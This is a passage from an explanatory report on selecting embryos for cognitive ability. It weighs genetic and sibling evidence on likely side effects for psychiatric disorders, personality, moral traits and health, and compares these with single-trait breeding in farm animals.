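| Schizophrenia | Lower | About the same | Fairly high for the direction, moderate for the size |
| Bipolar disorder | About the same | Higher | Moderate that any change is small |
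| Autism | Higher | Higher | Moderate; it depends on the type of autism |
| ADHD | Lower | Lower | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
| Depression | Slightly lower, if it changes | Slightly lower | Low |
| Anorexia | Slightly higher, if it changes | Higher | Low |

The evidence is strongest for schizophrenia because different methods gave consistent results. Besides the genetic correlation and the reasoning tests, Watson and colleagues' Mendelian randomization found lower odds of schizophrenia with higher IQ (an odds ratio of 0.62), although the estimated effect size varied considerably between individual variants.

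## Personality, antisocial behaviour and moral traits

Psychologists describe most differences in personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness to experience covers imagination and curiosity, conscientiousness covers organization and responsibility, and extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust, and neuroticism covers anxiety, low mood and volatility. Agreeableness comes closest to what most people mean by kindness, and it has the weakest genetic evidence of the five.

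### The 2026 study of the Big Five

Until recently, GWAS of personality were too small to be much use. Before 2025, geneticists had linked only three variants to conscientiousness and four to agreeableness. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), which appeared in *Nature* in September, combined data from 46 cohorts, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people per trait. It linked 1,260 variants to personality, 824 of them new. Common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the variation in each trait, or 9.3–13.3% with a questionnaire of typical reliability.

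Single genetic variants have very little effect on personality. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues report in their preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, that one copy of a typical extraversion variant would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. Polygenic scores built from all the variants predict between about 1% (agreeableness) and 3.6% (extraversion) of the variation in a trait.

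The weights in personality scores mostly reflect direct effects, unlike those for schooling. Differences in score between fraternal twins predicted differences in their personalities about 96% as well as scores predict personality among unrelated people. Schwaba and colleagues give corresponding figures of roughly 60% for schooling, 75% for externalizing problems and 80% for cognitive ability. Partners also hardly match on the genetics of personality, with genetic correlations of 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.37 for schooling.

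One referee, in the *Peer Review File* (2026), pointed out that these checks rule out large biases better than small ones. Agreeableness and neuroticism also did less well in the strictest check, where their direct and population effects correlated at 0.79 and 0.75. Even if the personality GWAS is unbiased, the genetic correlation between personality and schooling could still be biased, because the biases in the schooling GWAS remain.

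### Ability and personality

Schwaba and colleagues correlated the Big Five with 67 behaviors and outcomes, including years of schooling but no cognitive test. The genetic correlations with ability in the table therefore come from Demange and colleagues, who had to use older and much smaller personality studies. The observed correlations come from the largest meta-analysis of the subject, Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, and are corrected for measurement error. The last column applies the correlated-response formula to selecting the best of ten embryos, with the same score accuracy (0.78) as the schizophrenia forecast.

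| Trait | Variation explained by common variants | Observed correlation with ability | Genetic correlation with ability | Expected shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7.4% | 0.26 | about 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 8.3% | −0.08 | about −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.1% | 0.01 | −0.12 to −0.25 | −0.03 to −0.06 |
| Extraversion | 9.3% | −0.02 | −0.12 to −0.25 | −0.03 to −0.06 |
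| Agreeableness | 4.8% | −0.01 | −0.12 to −0.25 | −0.02 to −0.05 |

All five shifts are tiny. The largest, for openness, would move the average child from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

Openness is the only personality trait with a substantial observed correlation with intelligence. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis in which intellectually gifted people scored about half a standard deviation higher on it. Londono-Correa and colleagues linked openness to acquired knowledge but found hardly any genetic overlap between openness and reasoning or reaction time, so selecting embryos on a score built from pattern puzzles may not raise openness.

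Hindley, Shadrin and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate genetic analysis of personality and cognitive traits reveals abundant pleiotropy*, analyzed 35 questions and tests from UK Biobank and found an average genetic correlation of −0.15 between neuroticism and cognitive measures. Of the 431 genomic regions they identified, 360 affected the two in opposite directions, which suits parents who want higher ability and lower neuroticism. They also cite earlier work in which the general part of neuroticism was associated with lower cognitive ability, but the parts specific to tension and worry were associated with higher ability. Selecting for cognitive ability might therefore make children slightly less prone to misery but no less anxious.

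Conscientiousness is the most puzzling case, because its observed correlation with ability is close to zero but its genetic correlation is negative. The *Nature* study also found a negative genetic correlation between conscientiousness and schooling, although conscientious people generally do well at school. One possible explanation is that environmental influences offset the negative genetic correlation, perhaps because good schools improve both reasoning and work habits.

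In the *Peer Review File*, Schwaba and colleagues offer two other explanations for the result on schooling. Research volunteers tend to be both educated and conscientious, and this selection can create a spurious negative correlation between the two traits. Alternatively, conscientiousness may correlate positively with the non-cognitive part of schooling and negatively with the cognitive part, as Demange and colleagues found. A referee doubted that volunteer bias could explain the whole result.

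Each Big Five trait is also so broad that its components' correlations with another trait can cancel out. Within conscientiousness, Stanek and Ones report correlations with cognitive ability of 0.32 for industriousness, −0.06 for orderliness and −0.08 for cautiousness. A GWAS of conscientiousness as a whole can't show whether selection would produce people who work harder but are less tidy.

### Antisocial behavior and risk-taking

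Antisocial behaviour is conduct, such as assault or theft, that harms others or breaks important rules. Externalizing is a broader term for poorly controlled behaviour, which also includes heavy drinking, drug use and impulsiveness.

The Broad Antisocial Behavior Consortium published a GWAS of 85,359 people in 2022. It estimated genetic correlations of −0.40 between antisocial behavior and intelligence and −0.46 between antisocial behavior and years of schooling. These are about as strong as the correlations for ADHD, and favorable. Suppose common variants account for 8% of the variation in antisocial tendency. For the best of ten embryos, the expected shift is:

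1.09 × 0.78 × −0.40 × √0.08 = −0.10 standard deviations

If 5% of people would otherwise cross some threshold for serious antisocial behavior, the share falls to about 4.1%, or 9 fewer people per 1,000.

That forecast is probably too optimistic, because much of the correlation could reflect social circumstances. Children in poor neighborhoods have worse schools and more contact with crime and the police, which can create a false genetic overlap. Official records make this worse, since they only count people who get caught, and less able offenders may get caught more often. Within families, externalizing scores keep about three quarters of their power to predict externalizing behavior, which suggests substantial direct effects. But the overlap with ability could shrink much more, as it did for ADHD in Liao and colleagues' twins.

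School itself may explain part of the link. A child who finds lessons easy has less reason to skip them, and a teenager who stays in school has less time for crime. This effect would apply to a child born from a selected embryo, but its size would depend on the school and the neighborhood.

In an American sample, Schwaba and colleagues found that young people with higher scores for neuroticism and lower scores for agreeableness were more likely to have run away from home, been suspended from school or pulled a knife or gun on someone. Selection on ability should slightly lower neuroticism, which should make such behaviour less likely, but it may also slightly lower agreeableness, which would have the opposite effect.

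The best-known GWAS of externalizing, published in 2021, pooled data on 1.5 million people. It combined ADHD, problem drinking, smoking, cannabis use, willingness to take risks, number of sexual partners and age at first sex. Most of these, if they harm anyone, mainly harm the person who has them, so a low externalizing score is poor evidence of good character.

Willingness to take risks is barely related to ability. Stanek and Ones report observed correlations with ability of 0.03 for risk-taking, from fewer than 4,000 people, and 0.06 for sensation seeking. Genetic studies of risk tolerance have had over a million participants, but most answered only one question, whether they would describe themselves as someone who takes risks. A surgeon who attempts a difficult operation and a driver who runs red lights could both answer yes.

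### Kindness, trust, honesty and politics

Far more people have completed questionnaires about moral traits than have taken part in genetic studies of them. The next table gives Stanek and Ones' correlations between these traits and both general mental ability and fluid ability (reasoning).

| Questionnaire trait | General mental ability | Fluid ability |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.07 |
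| Trust | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Not being manipulative | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Lack of aggression | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Modesty | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Tolerance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The correlations for compassion and tolerance change sign between the columns. In the fluid-ability column, more able people score as both less manipulative and more Machiavellian, though the second result comes from only 1,070 people. Someone could cite this table selectively to argue either that intelligent people are kinder or that they are less kind.

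**Empathy.** The encouraging compassion figure of 0.26 is based on 357,568 people, nearly all of whom must come from Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students. Stanek and Ones (2023) report in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* that most results hardly change without that survey, but some become weaker. The fluid-ability figure comes from about 42,000 people and is slightly negative.

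In 2018, a group led by Varun Warrier published a GWAS of 46,861 23andMe customers who had completed the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire on understanding and responding to other people's feelings. Common variants explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and no single variant was clearly significant. The same group also studied a test in which people identify emotions from photographs of eyes. Scores on that test had positive genetic correlations with cognitive ability and schooling, so selecting embryos for cognitive ability should make children slightly better at reading faces. But this skill can help people deceive others as well as care for them, and the test doesn't measure concern for others.

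**Trust.** The questionnaire correlations are small, positive and fairly consistent. Economists also measure trust with a game in which a player sends some money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. A 2008 study of Swedish and American twins, led by David Cesarini, estimated that genes account for about 10–20% of the variation in both. The Big Five GWAS covers trust only as one part of agreeableness. Trust isn't obviously a virtue, because it partly reflects how well other people have treated someone, and able people may have been treated better.

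**Altruism.** In the dictator game, a player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Twin studies put the heritability of giving at about 20%. No GWAS of costly giving is anywhere near as large as the Big Five study. The correlation of zero for cooperation does not support the claim, sometimes made by supporters of embryo selection, that intelligent people are more altruistic. Even if intelligent people do give more, the reason might be that they have more money.

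**Honesty.** The evidence is weakest for honesty. The Big Five has no honesty trait, although a rival inventory, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility as a sixth. In a 2013 study, Swedish twins were asked whether it is acceptable to claim sick pay when healthy, dodge fares, evade taxes or take bribes. Genes explained an estimated quarter to two fifths of the variation in their answers, roughly. But the answers show only what people said about dishonesty, and a dishonest person can easily condemn tax evasion in a survey. Researchers can observe cheating directly in experiments, for instance by paying people for dice rolls that they report themselves, but such experiments are far too small for a GWAS.

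**Moral and political attitudes.** Some within-family evidence comes from a 2024 study by Tobias Edwards and colleagues. They studied over 300 American families with biological and adopted children, using IQ tests and polygenic scores for cognitive performance and schooling. Within families, siblings with higher polygenic scores were more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The same was true of siblings with higher IQs, even after the researchers controlled for socioeconomic circumstances.

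This is better evidence of a direct effect than any available for kindness or honesty, but the sample was small and came from one country at one time. The result may also reflect schooling more than moral judgment, since able children are more likely to attend universities, where liberal views are common. Where educated people hold other views, the same variants might be associated with those views instead. People who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether the effect is an improvement.

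### How weak measurement hides side effects

Random error in a measure makes its correlations with other things smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. Suppose a polygenic score for ability has a true effect of 0.10 on generosity. A good questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 would show an effect of 0.09. A single round of a money game, with a reliability of perhaps 0.2, would show 0.045. Researchers need about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, but about 3,900 to detect one of 0.045. A study of 1,000 people that used the game would probably miss the effect, and journalists might wrongly report that selection for ability has no effect on generosity.

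Genetic correlations are less vulnerable to measurement error. Schwaba and colleagues explain in the *Peer Review File* that random error does not shrink them, because it weakens the genetic signal and the overlap by the same proportion. But it widens the margin of error, which for a badly measured trait can easily include both a harmful side effect and a beneficial one.

Larger samples don't help if people misjudge or misreport themselves in a consistent way. A GWAS of self-reported honesty would partly be a GWAS of wanting to look honest. The *Nature* study tested for this in Estonia, where friends and relatives also rated about 20,000 participants. The genetic correlation between self-ratings and others' ratings averaged 0.84, so personality questionnaires don't just record people's opinions of themselves. The correlation was lower for conscientiousness, at 0.68.

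Agreeableness did well in the Estonian test, but its average genetic correlation between cohorts was only 0.45, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the other four traits. Agreeableness questionnaires seem to measure partly different things in different cohorts. Schwaba and colleagues also found that people with variants associated with agreeableness were more likely to complete optional questionnaires, so the least agreeable people are probably missing from the data.

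Parents can protect a trait from selection only if it has been measured well enough to produce a usable polygenic score. To stop selection for ability from lowering agreeableness, they would need to include an agreeableness score when ranking embryos. The existing score is weak. In twins, a score one standard deviation higher goes with agreeableness about 0.125 standard deviations higher, so a couple who chose among ten embryos on agreeableness alone would gain 1.09 × 0.125 = 0.14 standard deviations. That is more than the expected loss of 0.02 to 0.05, so parents could offset the loss by giving up some of the gain in ability. Honesty has no usable score, so even parents who care about it a great deal have to give it a weight of zero in the ranking.

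### Is personality genetics mostly non-additive?

Twin studies put the heritability of personality at around 50%, several times what common variants explain. Some people conclude that most of the genetics of personality is non-additive, meaning that a variant's effect depends on which others a person carries. A polygenic score adds up the separate effects of variants, so it would miss most of these non-additive effects.

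The argument has some support from twin studies, many of which find that identical twins are more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins. If the effects of variants just added up, fraternal twins should be at least half as alike as identical twins. Correlations of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.18 for fraternal twins, for example, suggest that particular combinations of variants matter, since identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few.

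However, the gap has other explanations. Michel Nivard, a co-author of the *Nature* study, told Live Science (*1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*) that GWAS may miss rare variants that run in particular families, and that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics. Poor questionnaires also lower the GWAS figures.

A newer method tests whether sibling pairs who share more DNA are more alike, using the fact that ordinary siblings share anywhere from about 40% to 60% by chance. The *Peer Review File* cites heritability estimates from this method of 34% for well-being, 44% for risk-taking and 48% for preferring to talk rather than listen. So a good deal of the missing heritability is probably genetic. It may be mostly non-additive, but nobody has demonstrated this, and this method can't show how much is non-additive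 because it counts rare variants and some interactions together.

Whether genetic effects on personality are mostly non-additive matters less for embryo selection than it might seem. A score that adds up separate effects changes other traits, on average, only through the variants' average effects, which a GWAS measures. Suppose a variant in the ability score raises kindness by 0.04 standard deviations in people who also carry a second variant, and lowers it by 0.04 in everyone else. If half the population carries the second variant, the average effect is zero. Choosing embryos with the first variant would make children slightly kinder in some families and slightly less kind in others, without changing the average. If personality were mostly non-additive, its average response to selection on ability would be small, but the outcome for a particular couple would be harder to predict.

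### Kinder or more honest?

There is fair evidence that selecting for ability makes children slightly more open to experience, at least if the score reflects knowledge as well as reasoning. It probably also makes them slightly less antisocial, though by less than the published genetic correlation implies. In America today, it may also make them a little more socially liberal.

The evidence doesn't settle whether kindness is positively or negatively correlated with cognitive ability. The genetic correlation with agreeableness is negative, but it comes from small studies of unrelated people, and the questionnaire results for compassion vary with the ability test used. There is no usable estimate of the genetic correlation for honesty. The data therefore don't support claims that selecting for ability will produce better people, or that it will produce clever psychopaths.

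It is easier to estimate how large the effect on kindness could be than to tell its direction. Suppose common variants explain 10% of the variation in kindness, about as much as they do for the Big Five on a good questionnaire. If kindness and ability had a genetic correlation of 0.3, positive or negative, selecting the best of ten embryos for ability would change kindness by 0.08 standard deviations in that direction. Even with a perfect correlation, which is implausible, the change would be only 0.27. A parent choosing one embryo can reasonably regard this as a minor risk, because siblings already differ in kindness by far more. It would matter more if a large part of a population selected on the same score for several generations, because small shifts in the same direction would add up.

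## Checking the forecast against people who already have high scores

The top-scoring embryo of ten has a genome that the same parents could have passed on naturally, and hundreds of millions of people already have scores as high. Researchers can study those people now to see whether high ability scores come with serious harm, without waiting for the selected children to grow up.

The comparison is most useful between siblings, since family background could otherwise hide a harm or create an apparent benefit. The method works only for traits that someone has measured, and only up to scores that enough people already have.

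### The sibling test of a commercial score

Herasight's researchers published the most extensive check so far in the journal *Intelligence and Cognitive Abilities* in April 2026. Their paper, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), contains the sibling result that the company's preprint had reported. They kept all siblings in UK Biobank out of the data used to build the score, and then tested the score on 4,642 pairs of them with two models:

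test result = constant + β × score + error

test result = family's own constant + δ × score + error

The first model compares everyone with everyone else and estimates the population effect, β, as 0.406. Squaring β gives the 16.4% of variance explained that Herasight advertises. The second model compares people only with their own siblings and estimates the direct effect, δ, as 0.355. That is 88% of β, with an uncertainty range of about 78% to 98%.

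The researchers repeated the test on 736 pairs from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows American children from the age of 9 or 10. The score kept 96% of its effect, but with so few pairs the true figure could be as low as 70%. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated* used other scores in the same cohort and found that their associations with cognition came mostly from differences between families. So the American data don't settle how much of the effect remains.

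UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test has a reliability of only about 0.61, which weakens the correlation, and the researchers corrected for this:

effect on ability = 0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456

This is where the effect of about 0.45 in the gain formula comes from. The correction is reasonable for embryos, because a genome affects a child's ability but not the child's luck on one test. It assumes that everything stable in a 13-question test is general ability, although some of it must be a knack for that kind of question. As a check, the researchers estimated ability from several tests in 36,126 people and got 0.44, so the correction probably doesn't exaggerate the effect much.

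It may also explain why the sellers' effect seemed too large for The Infinitesimal's heritability of 14%. If that 14% came from a test as noisy as UK Biobank's, the same correction raises it to 23%. The score's implied accuracy then falls from an impossible 1.2 to 0.94, which is still suspiciously high.

### What else differs between the siblings

Herasight's researchers also tested whether the sibling with the higher score differed in other ways. The last column multiplies each effect by 1.09, the multiplier for the best of ten embryos.

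| Outcome | Difference per standard deviation of score | Expected shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational status | 0.157 | 0.17 |
| Educational attainment | 0.154 | 0.17 |
| Family income | 0.104 | 0.11 |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.102 | 0.11 |
| Self-rated health | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | −0.049 | −0.05 |

The neuroticism result is a direct test of an earlier forecast. The genetic correlation implied a shift of −0.04 for the best of ten embryos, and the sibling data give −0.05. *Educational attainment and mental health outcomes*, a study of 61,880 Norwegian and British siblings, similarly found that genetic predisposition to more schooling was associated with lower neuroticism about as strongly within families as among unrelated people.

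The researchers found no effect on general happiness or satisfaction with work, though they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect one. The data don't support parents' hope that a cleverer child will be happier.

The analysis of physical disease covered 19 common conditions in up to 17,661 sets of siblings. The direct effects on all five heart and metabolic conditions were protective, though only the effect on high blood pressure was clearly distinguishable from chance. Most estimates for cancers and immune disorders were small or imprecise. There was no sign of an effect on Alzheimer's disease, but only 461 of the siblings had it, and most were still too young to have developed it. For 14 of the 19 conditions, the direct effect had the same sign as the population effect, and 12 of those 14 direct effects were protective. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but both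 sets of estimates came from the same people, so chance differences in the sample would push both in the same direction.

### Twenty psychological traits in American children

The screen for psychological side effects covered 20 traits in about 5,600 to 5,940 ABCD children of European ancestry. Children with higher scores had fewer psychotic-like symptoms (−0.126 standard deviations per standard deviation of score), fewer ADHD symptoms (−0.116), fewer externalizing problems (−0.095), fewer sleep problems (−0.053) and more positive emotions (0.103). They also had slightly fewer autistic traits (−0.039), but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers conclude that their data give little support for substantial harmful pleiotropy.

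This conclusion goes further than the screen can support, mainly because the screen compared unrelated children. The researchers had good reason to do this, since 736 sibling pairs could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or more, larger than any they found. They also warn readers to treat the results as indicating direction, not size. But even the direction is uncertain when family background can have the opposite effect. Much of the ADHD association could disappear when siblings are compared, as it did in Liao and colleagues' twins.

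The children were also too young when they were screened, at 9 or 10, to test the forecasts for anorexia, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. These disorders rarely appear before adolescence. Anorexia is one of the two disorders that the paper lists as common worries about ability scores.

Autism is the other, and the screen contradicts the forecast for it. Hope and colleagues' genetic correlation implies that a one standard deviation increase in score raises autism liability by about 0.06, but autistic traits in the screen fell by 0.04. This is possibly because the ABCD measure is a short questionnaire about social behavior. Parents may give high ratings to inattentive or disruptive children, who have lower ability scores on average. Liao and colleagues' sibling comparison supports the forecast, since twins with higher autism scores did better on cognitive tests. A questionnaire result from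 unrelated children isn't enough to outweigh that evidence, so the forecast of a slightly higher autism risk should stand for now.

The screen didn't cover kindness, honesty or any other moral trait, except that externalizing problems can include hurting people. The closest evidence comes from *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*, in which British twins, their parents and their teachers rated the twins' prosocial behavior, such as sharing and helping. Combining all raters and ages, twins with higher polygenic scores, built from intelligence and schooling data, had fewer conduct problems (an association of −0.21) but were, if anything, slightly less prosocial (−0.05). The prosocial result was inconsistent between raters and ages, and again came from comparing families, so it may not be meaningful.

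Everyone who wrote the Herasight paper works for the company and owns shares in it. They withheld the full recipe for the score, and one of the three referees strongly recommended rejection for that reason. The editors accepted the paper but noted that nobody outside the company can verify the 16.4%. The secrecy also makes side effects harder to find, because other researchers can't calculate the score in samples that include data on anorexia or generosity.

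The details the company does disclose suggest that the score doesn't measure only ability. Besides using data on correlated traits, the researchers used a neural network to predict missing test results from demographic, socioeconomic and occupational information. This could have brought some of the genetics of social status into the score, even though they left out years of schooling.

### Do the side effects run through ability itself?

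The researchers argue that the associations in their screen are consequences of ability. On this account, children with high scores are more able, so they cope better at school and therefore misbehave less. The score would then have no side effects of its own, and anyone could forecast the outcome of selection by looking at what able people are like.

They tested this with a scaling argument. Let b be the association of true ability with some trait, and r the correlation between the score and true ability. If the score is related to the trait only through ability, then:

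association of score with trait = r × b

association of measured ability with trait = √reliability × b

The score's predicted association with a trait, divided by measured ability's association with that trait, is r ÷ √reliability, which is the same for every trait. If this ratio is one half, and measured ability has an association of −0.20 with one trait and 0.10 with another, the score's associations should be −0.10 and 0.05.

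Across the 20 traits, the researchers fitted a line through the origin with a slope of 0.54 (standard error 0.03). The score's correlation with measured ability, which should equal r × √reliability, was 0.38. Multiplying 0.54 by 0.38 gives r², so r is 0.45. Dividing 0.38 by 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70. These estimates agree fairly well with those from other methods, which had put r between 0.43 and 0.52 and the reliability at 0.80.

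The scaling test is good evidence that the developers didn't accidentally build in many variants that affect, say, anxiety but not ability, because anxiety would then lie far from the line. The test can't show that ability causes the other differences, though. If family wealth raised both the score and the child's ability, and also reduced behavior problems, score and ability would have proportional associations with behavior even if neither affected it. The same pattern would appear if variants that raise ability also affected behavior directly, in roughly constant proportion.

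The test also doesn't rule out a possibility that Astral Codex Ten conceded, that good homes hide a genetic harm by cancelling it out. In that case, the harmed trait could have no association with either the score or measured ability among unrelated children, and so would lie exactly on the line. Repeating the test with differences between siblings would remove the influence of the home.

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer doubts that any such analysis can reveal causes. In *The New Eugenics Companies*, he calls a polygenic score a "correlation accumulator" and describes pleiotropy as a way of admitting that nobody understands how the score works. He is right about the mechanism, but parents can learn the average result from a comparison of siblings without understanding it. Not knowing the mechanism matters more when conditions change, because nobody can tell which of today's effects depend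 on today's schools or diets.

### The mental health of very able people

If side effects do run mainly through ability, people with very high ability should show what to expect. The best-known support for the popular belief that high ability brings anxiety and depression is a survey of 3,715 members of American Mensa, which admits people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, point out that adults often have a child tested because of behavior problems, and that people who join Mensa are unlikely to be typical of those who qualify.

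Williams and colleagues used UK Biobank instead, comparing 16,137 people whose ability was at least two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 people in the broad middle range. The high-ability group had about 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They were also less neurotic and socially isolated. The study found no difference in other mental disorders, but it had too few cases of anorexia, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to be informative about them.

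Very able people did have more eczema and nearly twice the odds of being short-sighted. Education explained little of the difference in eyesight, and Williams and colleagues cite evidence that intelligence and short-sightedness share genetic causes. Parents who select embryos for ability can probably expect a slightly higher chance that their child will need glasses, a side effect that is rarely mentioned in the debate.

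UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average, which could hide problems. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using military records of 272,351 Norwegian men, about 96% of those born in the country in the 1970s and still alive. The army tested their cognitive ability at around 18, and the researchers counted the mental disorders that primary care doctors diagnosed in them between the ages of 36 and 40. In the lowest of nine ability groups, 30% had a disorder, compared with 10% in the highest, which contained the top 4%. The share fell at every step from the lowest group to the highest.

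One step on this nine-point scale is 7.5 IQ points, almost exactly the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Among brothers, each step up was associated with 10% lower odds of any mental disorder, 17% lower odds of ADHD, 12% lower odds of schizophrenia and 6% lower odds of depression. The forecast from genetic correlations was a 24% lower risk of schizophrenia, so the association among brothers is in the same direction but about half as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because brothers also differ in ability for reasons unrelated to DNA, errors in the test weaken the association, and an illness already developing at 18 could lower a man's score. Nordmo and colleagues didn't analyze autism or anorexia.

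Bipolar disorder is again the exception. In Norway it had only a weak association with ability. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reviews two cohorts, from New Zealand and Sweden, in which able people had a higher risk of bipolar disorder but a lower risk of every other disorder studied. In the other Swedish study, of a million conscripts, the raised risk at the top applied only to men with no other psychiatric diagnosis. Psychiatric News reports 1,079 such cases. At the average rate, about 43 of them would be in the top 4% of men, so a small number of extra cases could produce an apparent excess.

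### Very able people don't have extreme scores

People can be very able because of a high score, but also because of rare variants, upbringing or luck. If the score correlates at 0.5 with ability, people more than two standard deviations above the mean in ability, who average about 2.4, have an average score only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. That is close to the 1.09 expected for the highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents. Samples of very able people are therefore a fair guide to selection by average couples, but not to scores three or four standard deviations above the mean.

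The average score of people with extreme traits can be lower still. In *Striking Departures from Polygenic Architecture in the Tails of Complex Traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked the polygenic scores of people in the top and bottom 1% for each of 74 traits in UK Biobank. For 68 traits, the scores in at least one tail differed from what was expected, and in most of those tails they were closer to average than expected. Very short people, for instance, often owe their height to a rare variant with a large effect that the score leaves out.

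For ability, this probably matters more at the low end. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* explains that when natural selection favors higher values of a trait, rare variants with large effects collect in the lower tail. *Thinking positively*, a review of the genetics of high intelligence, links rare new mutations to severe intellectual disability and treats high intelligence as the upper end of normal variation.

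Looking directly at people with extreme scores avoids the problem, but there are very few of them. Among the 10,346 British twins with DNA data in *Charting the cognitive development of children*, only 19 had scores more than three standard deviations above average. From middle childhood they had IQs of about 110, and their behavior problems did not differ noticeably from the average, though in a group of 19 only a very large difference would have been noticeable. The researchers also tested whether the score's effects grow or shrink toward the extremes across the whole sample, and found no sign of either. This supports using the straight-line formula for high scores within the range of the data.

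The next table shows how many people we would expect above various scores in a database of 500,000, about the size of UK Biobank, if scores follow a bell curve and the spread among siblings stays the same.

| Score (standard deviations above average) | People above it | Expected in 500,000 | How selection could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14% | 68,000 | Best of ten embryos, average parents |
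| 2.1 | 1.8% | 8,900 | Best of ten, parents averaging 1 |
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 480 | Best of ten, parents averaging 2 |
| 5.5 | 1 in 50 million | 0 | Best of ten in each of five generations |

After one round of selection, nearly all children would still have scores similar to those of thousands of existing people. But if both parents have very high scores, their child's score could already be too high for researchers to study a rare disorder in comparable people, because 480 people with similar scores would include only about five cases of a disorder that affects 1%. After several generations of selection on the same score, practically nobody would be left to compare with. Animal breeders have pushed single traits that far, so any direct evidence has to come from their work.

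### A sibling study that would settle more

A better test would calculate the ability score for pairs of adult siblings, measure the traits that parents worry about, and check whether the sibling with the higher score differs from the other on those traits. The researchers should publish the list of traits in advance so that they can't leave out inconvenient results.

Suppose they want to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations per standard deviation of score, about the size of the schooling score's forecast effect on bipolar liability. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the study needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than the effect. If siblings correlate at 0.2 on the trait and 0.5 on the score, the number of pairs is:

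2 × (1 − 0.2) × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = about 5,000

The errors in Herasight's sibling analysis were somewhat larger than this formula implies, so 7,000 pairs would be safer. Testing 20 traits with a correction for the number of tests raises the requirement to about 13,000 pairs. A poor measure, such as a single round of a money game, could raise it at least fivefold.

Rare disorders are harder to test, because most pairs contain no affected sibling and add almost no information. For a disorder that affects 1% of people, detecting an effect of 0.05 on liability would take nearly 90,000 ordinary pairs. Starting from patients is more practical, because about 1,800 pairs in which only one sibling has the disorder would give roughly the same power, and hospital registers could help find them. For anorexia, bipolar disorder and autism, this design would replace most of the guesswork in the current forecasts.

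UK Biobank has enough siblings to test 20 well-measured traits. But none of its main measures captures honesty or kindness well, so researchers would have to give the siblings new questionnaires and experiments, and preferably collect ratings from people who know them. They would also need the sellers to calculate the siblings' scores or release the weights. Otherwise, they could use a score built from public data, which would test selection on ability in general but not the product that parents are buying.

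## Single-trait selection in farm animals and the move to multi-trait indexes

Farm animals show what happens when breeders select for one trait over many generations, which nobody has done in people. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviews the results in chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. It reports that Dutch broilers (chickens raised for meat) gained about 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 by 1996. Breeders got the growth and milk they wanted, but also lame chickens with failing hearts and cows that were hard to get pregnant. Many breeders now score several traits at once, and parents can do the same with embryos.

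### Chickens selected for growth

One experiment raised commercial broilers from 1991 alongside a line that breeders had left unselected since 1957. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the old line. Most of the modern birds' deaths after the third week involved sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often accompanies heart failure). A cartilage defect in the leg bone affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the old line.

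At roughly one generation a year, that gap is more than 30 generations of selection. The two lines came from different populations, so part of the difference may have existed before selection began. But experiments that bred heavy and light lines for comparison also found side effects. In one, 17.1% of the heavy line's eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% of the light line's.

Selection for weight also seems to have changed the birds' appetite. Researchers force-fed day-old chicks to see how much more they could hold than they ate by choice. Light-line chicks could hold 150% more, but heavy-line chicks could hold nothing extra, apparently because they already ate until their gut was full. The breeders had measured only weight, and a bird that doesn't feel full eats more and grows heavier.

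Resistance to infection also declined. When the bacterial disease erysipelas broke out among turkeys, it killed 11.8% of a line selected for weight and 1.6% of an unselected line. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selection for fast growth had a large negative effect on immune function in poultry.

Effects on behavior are less consistent. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selection for body weight made poultry less aggressive in one study, but selection for egg production has produced more aggressive hens, and selection for lean growth has favored more fearful pigs.

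### Milk yield and fertility

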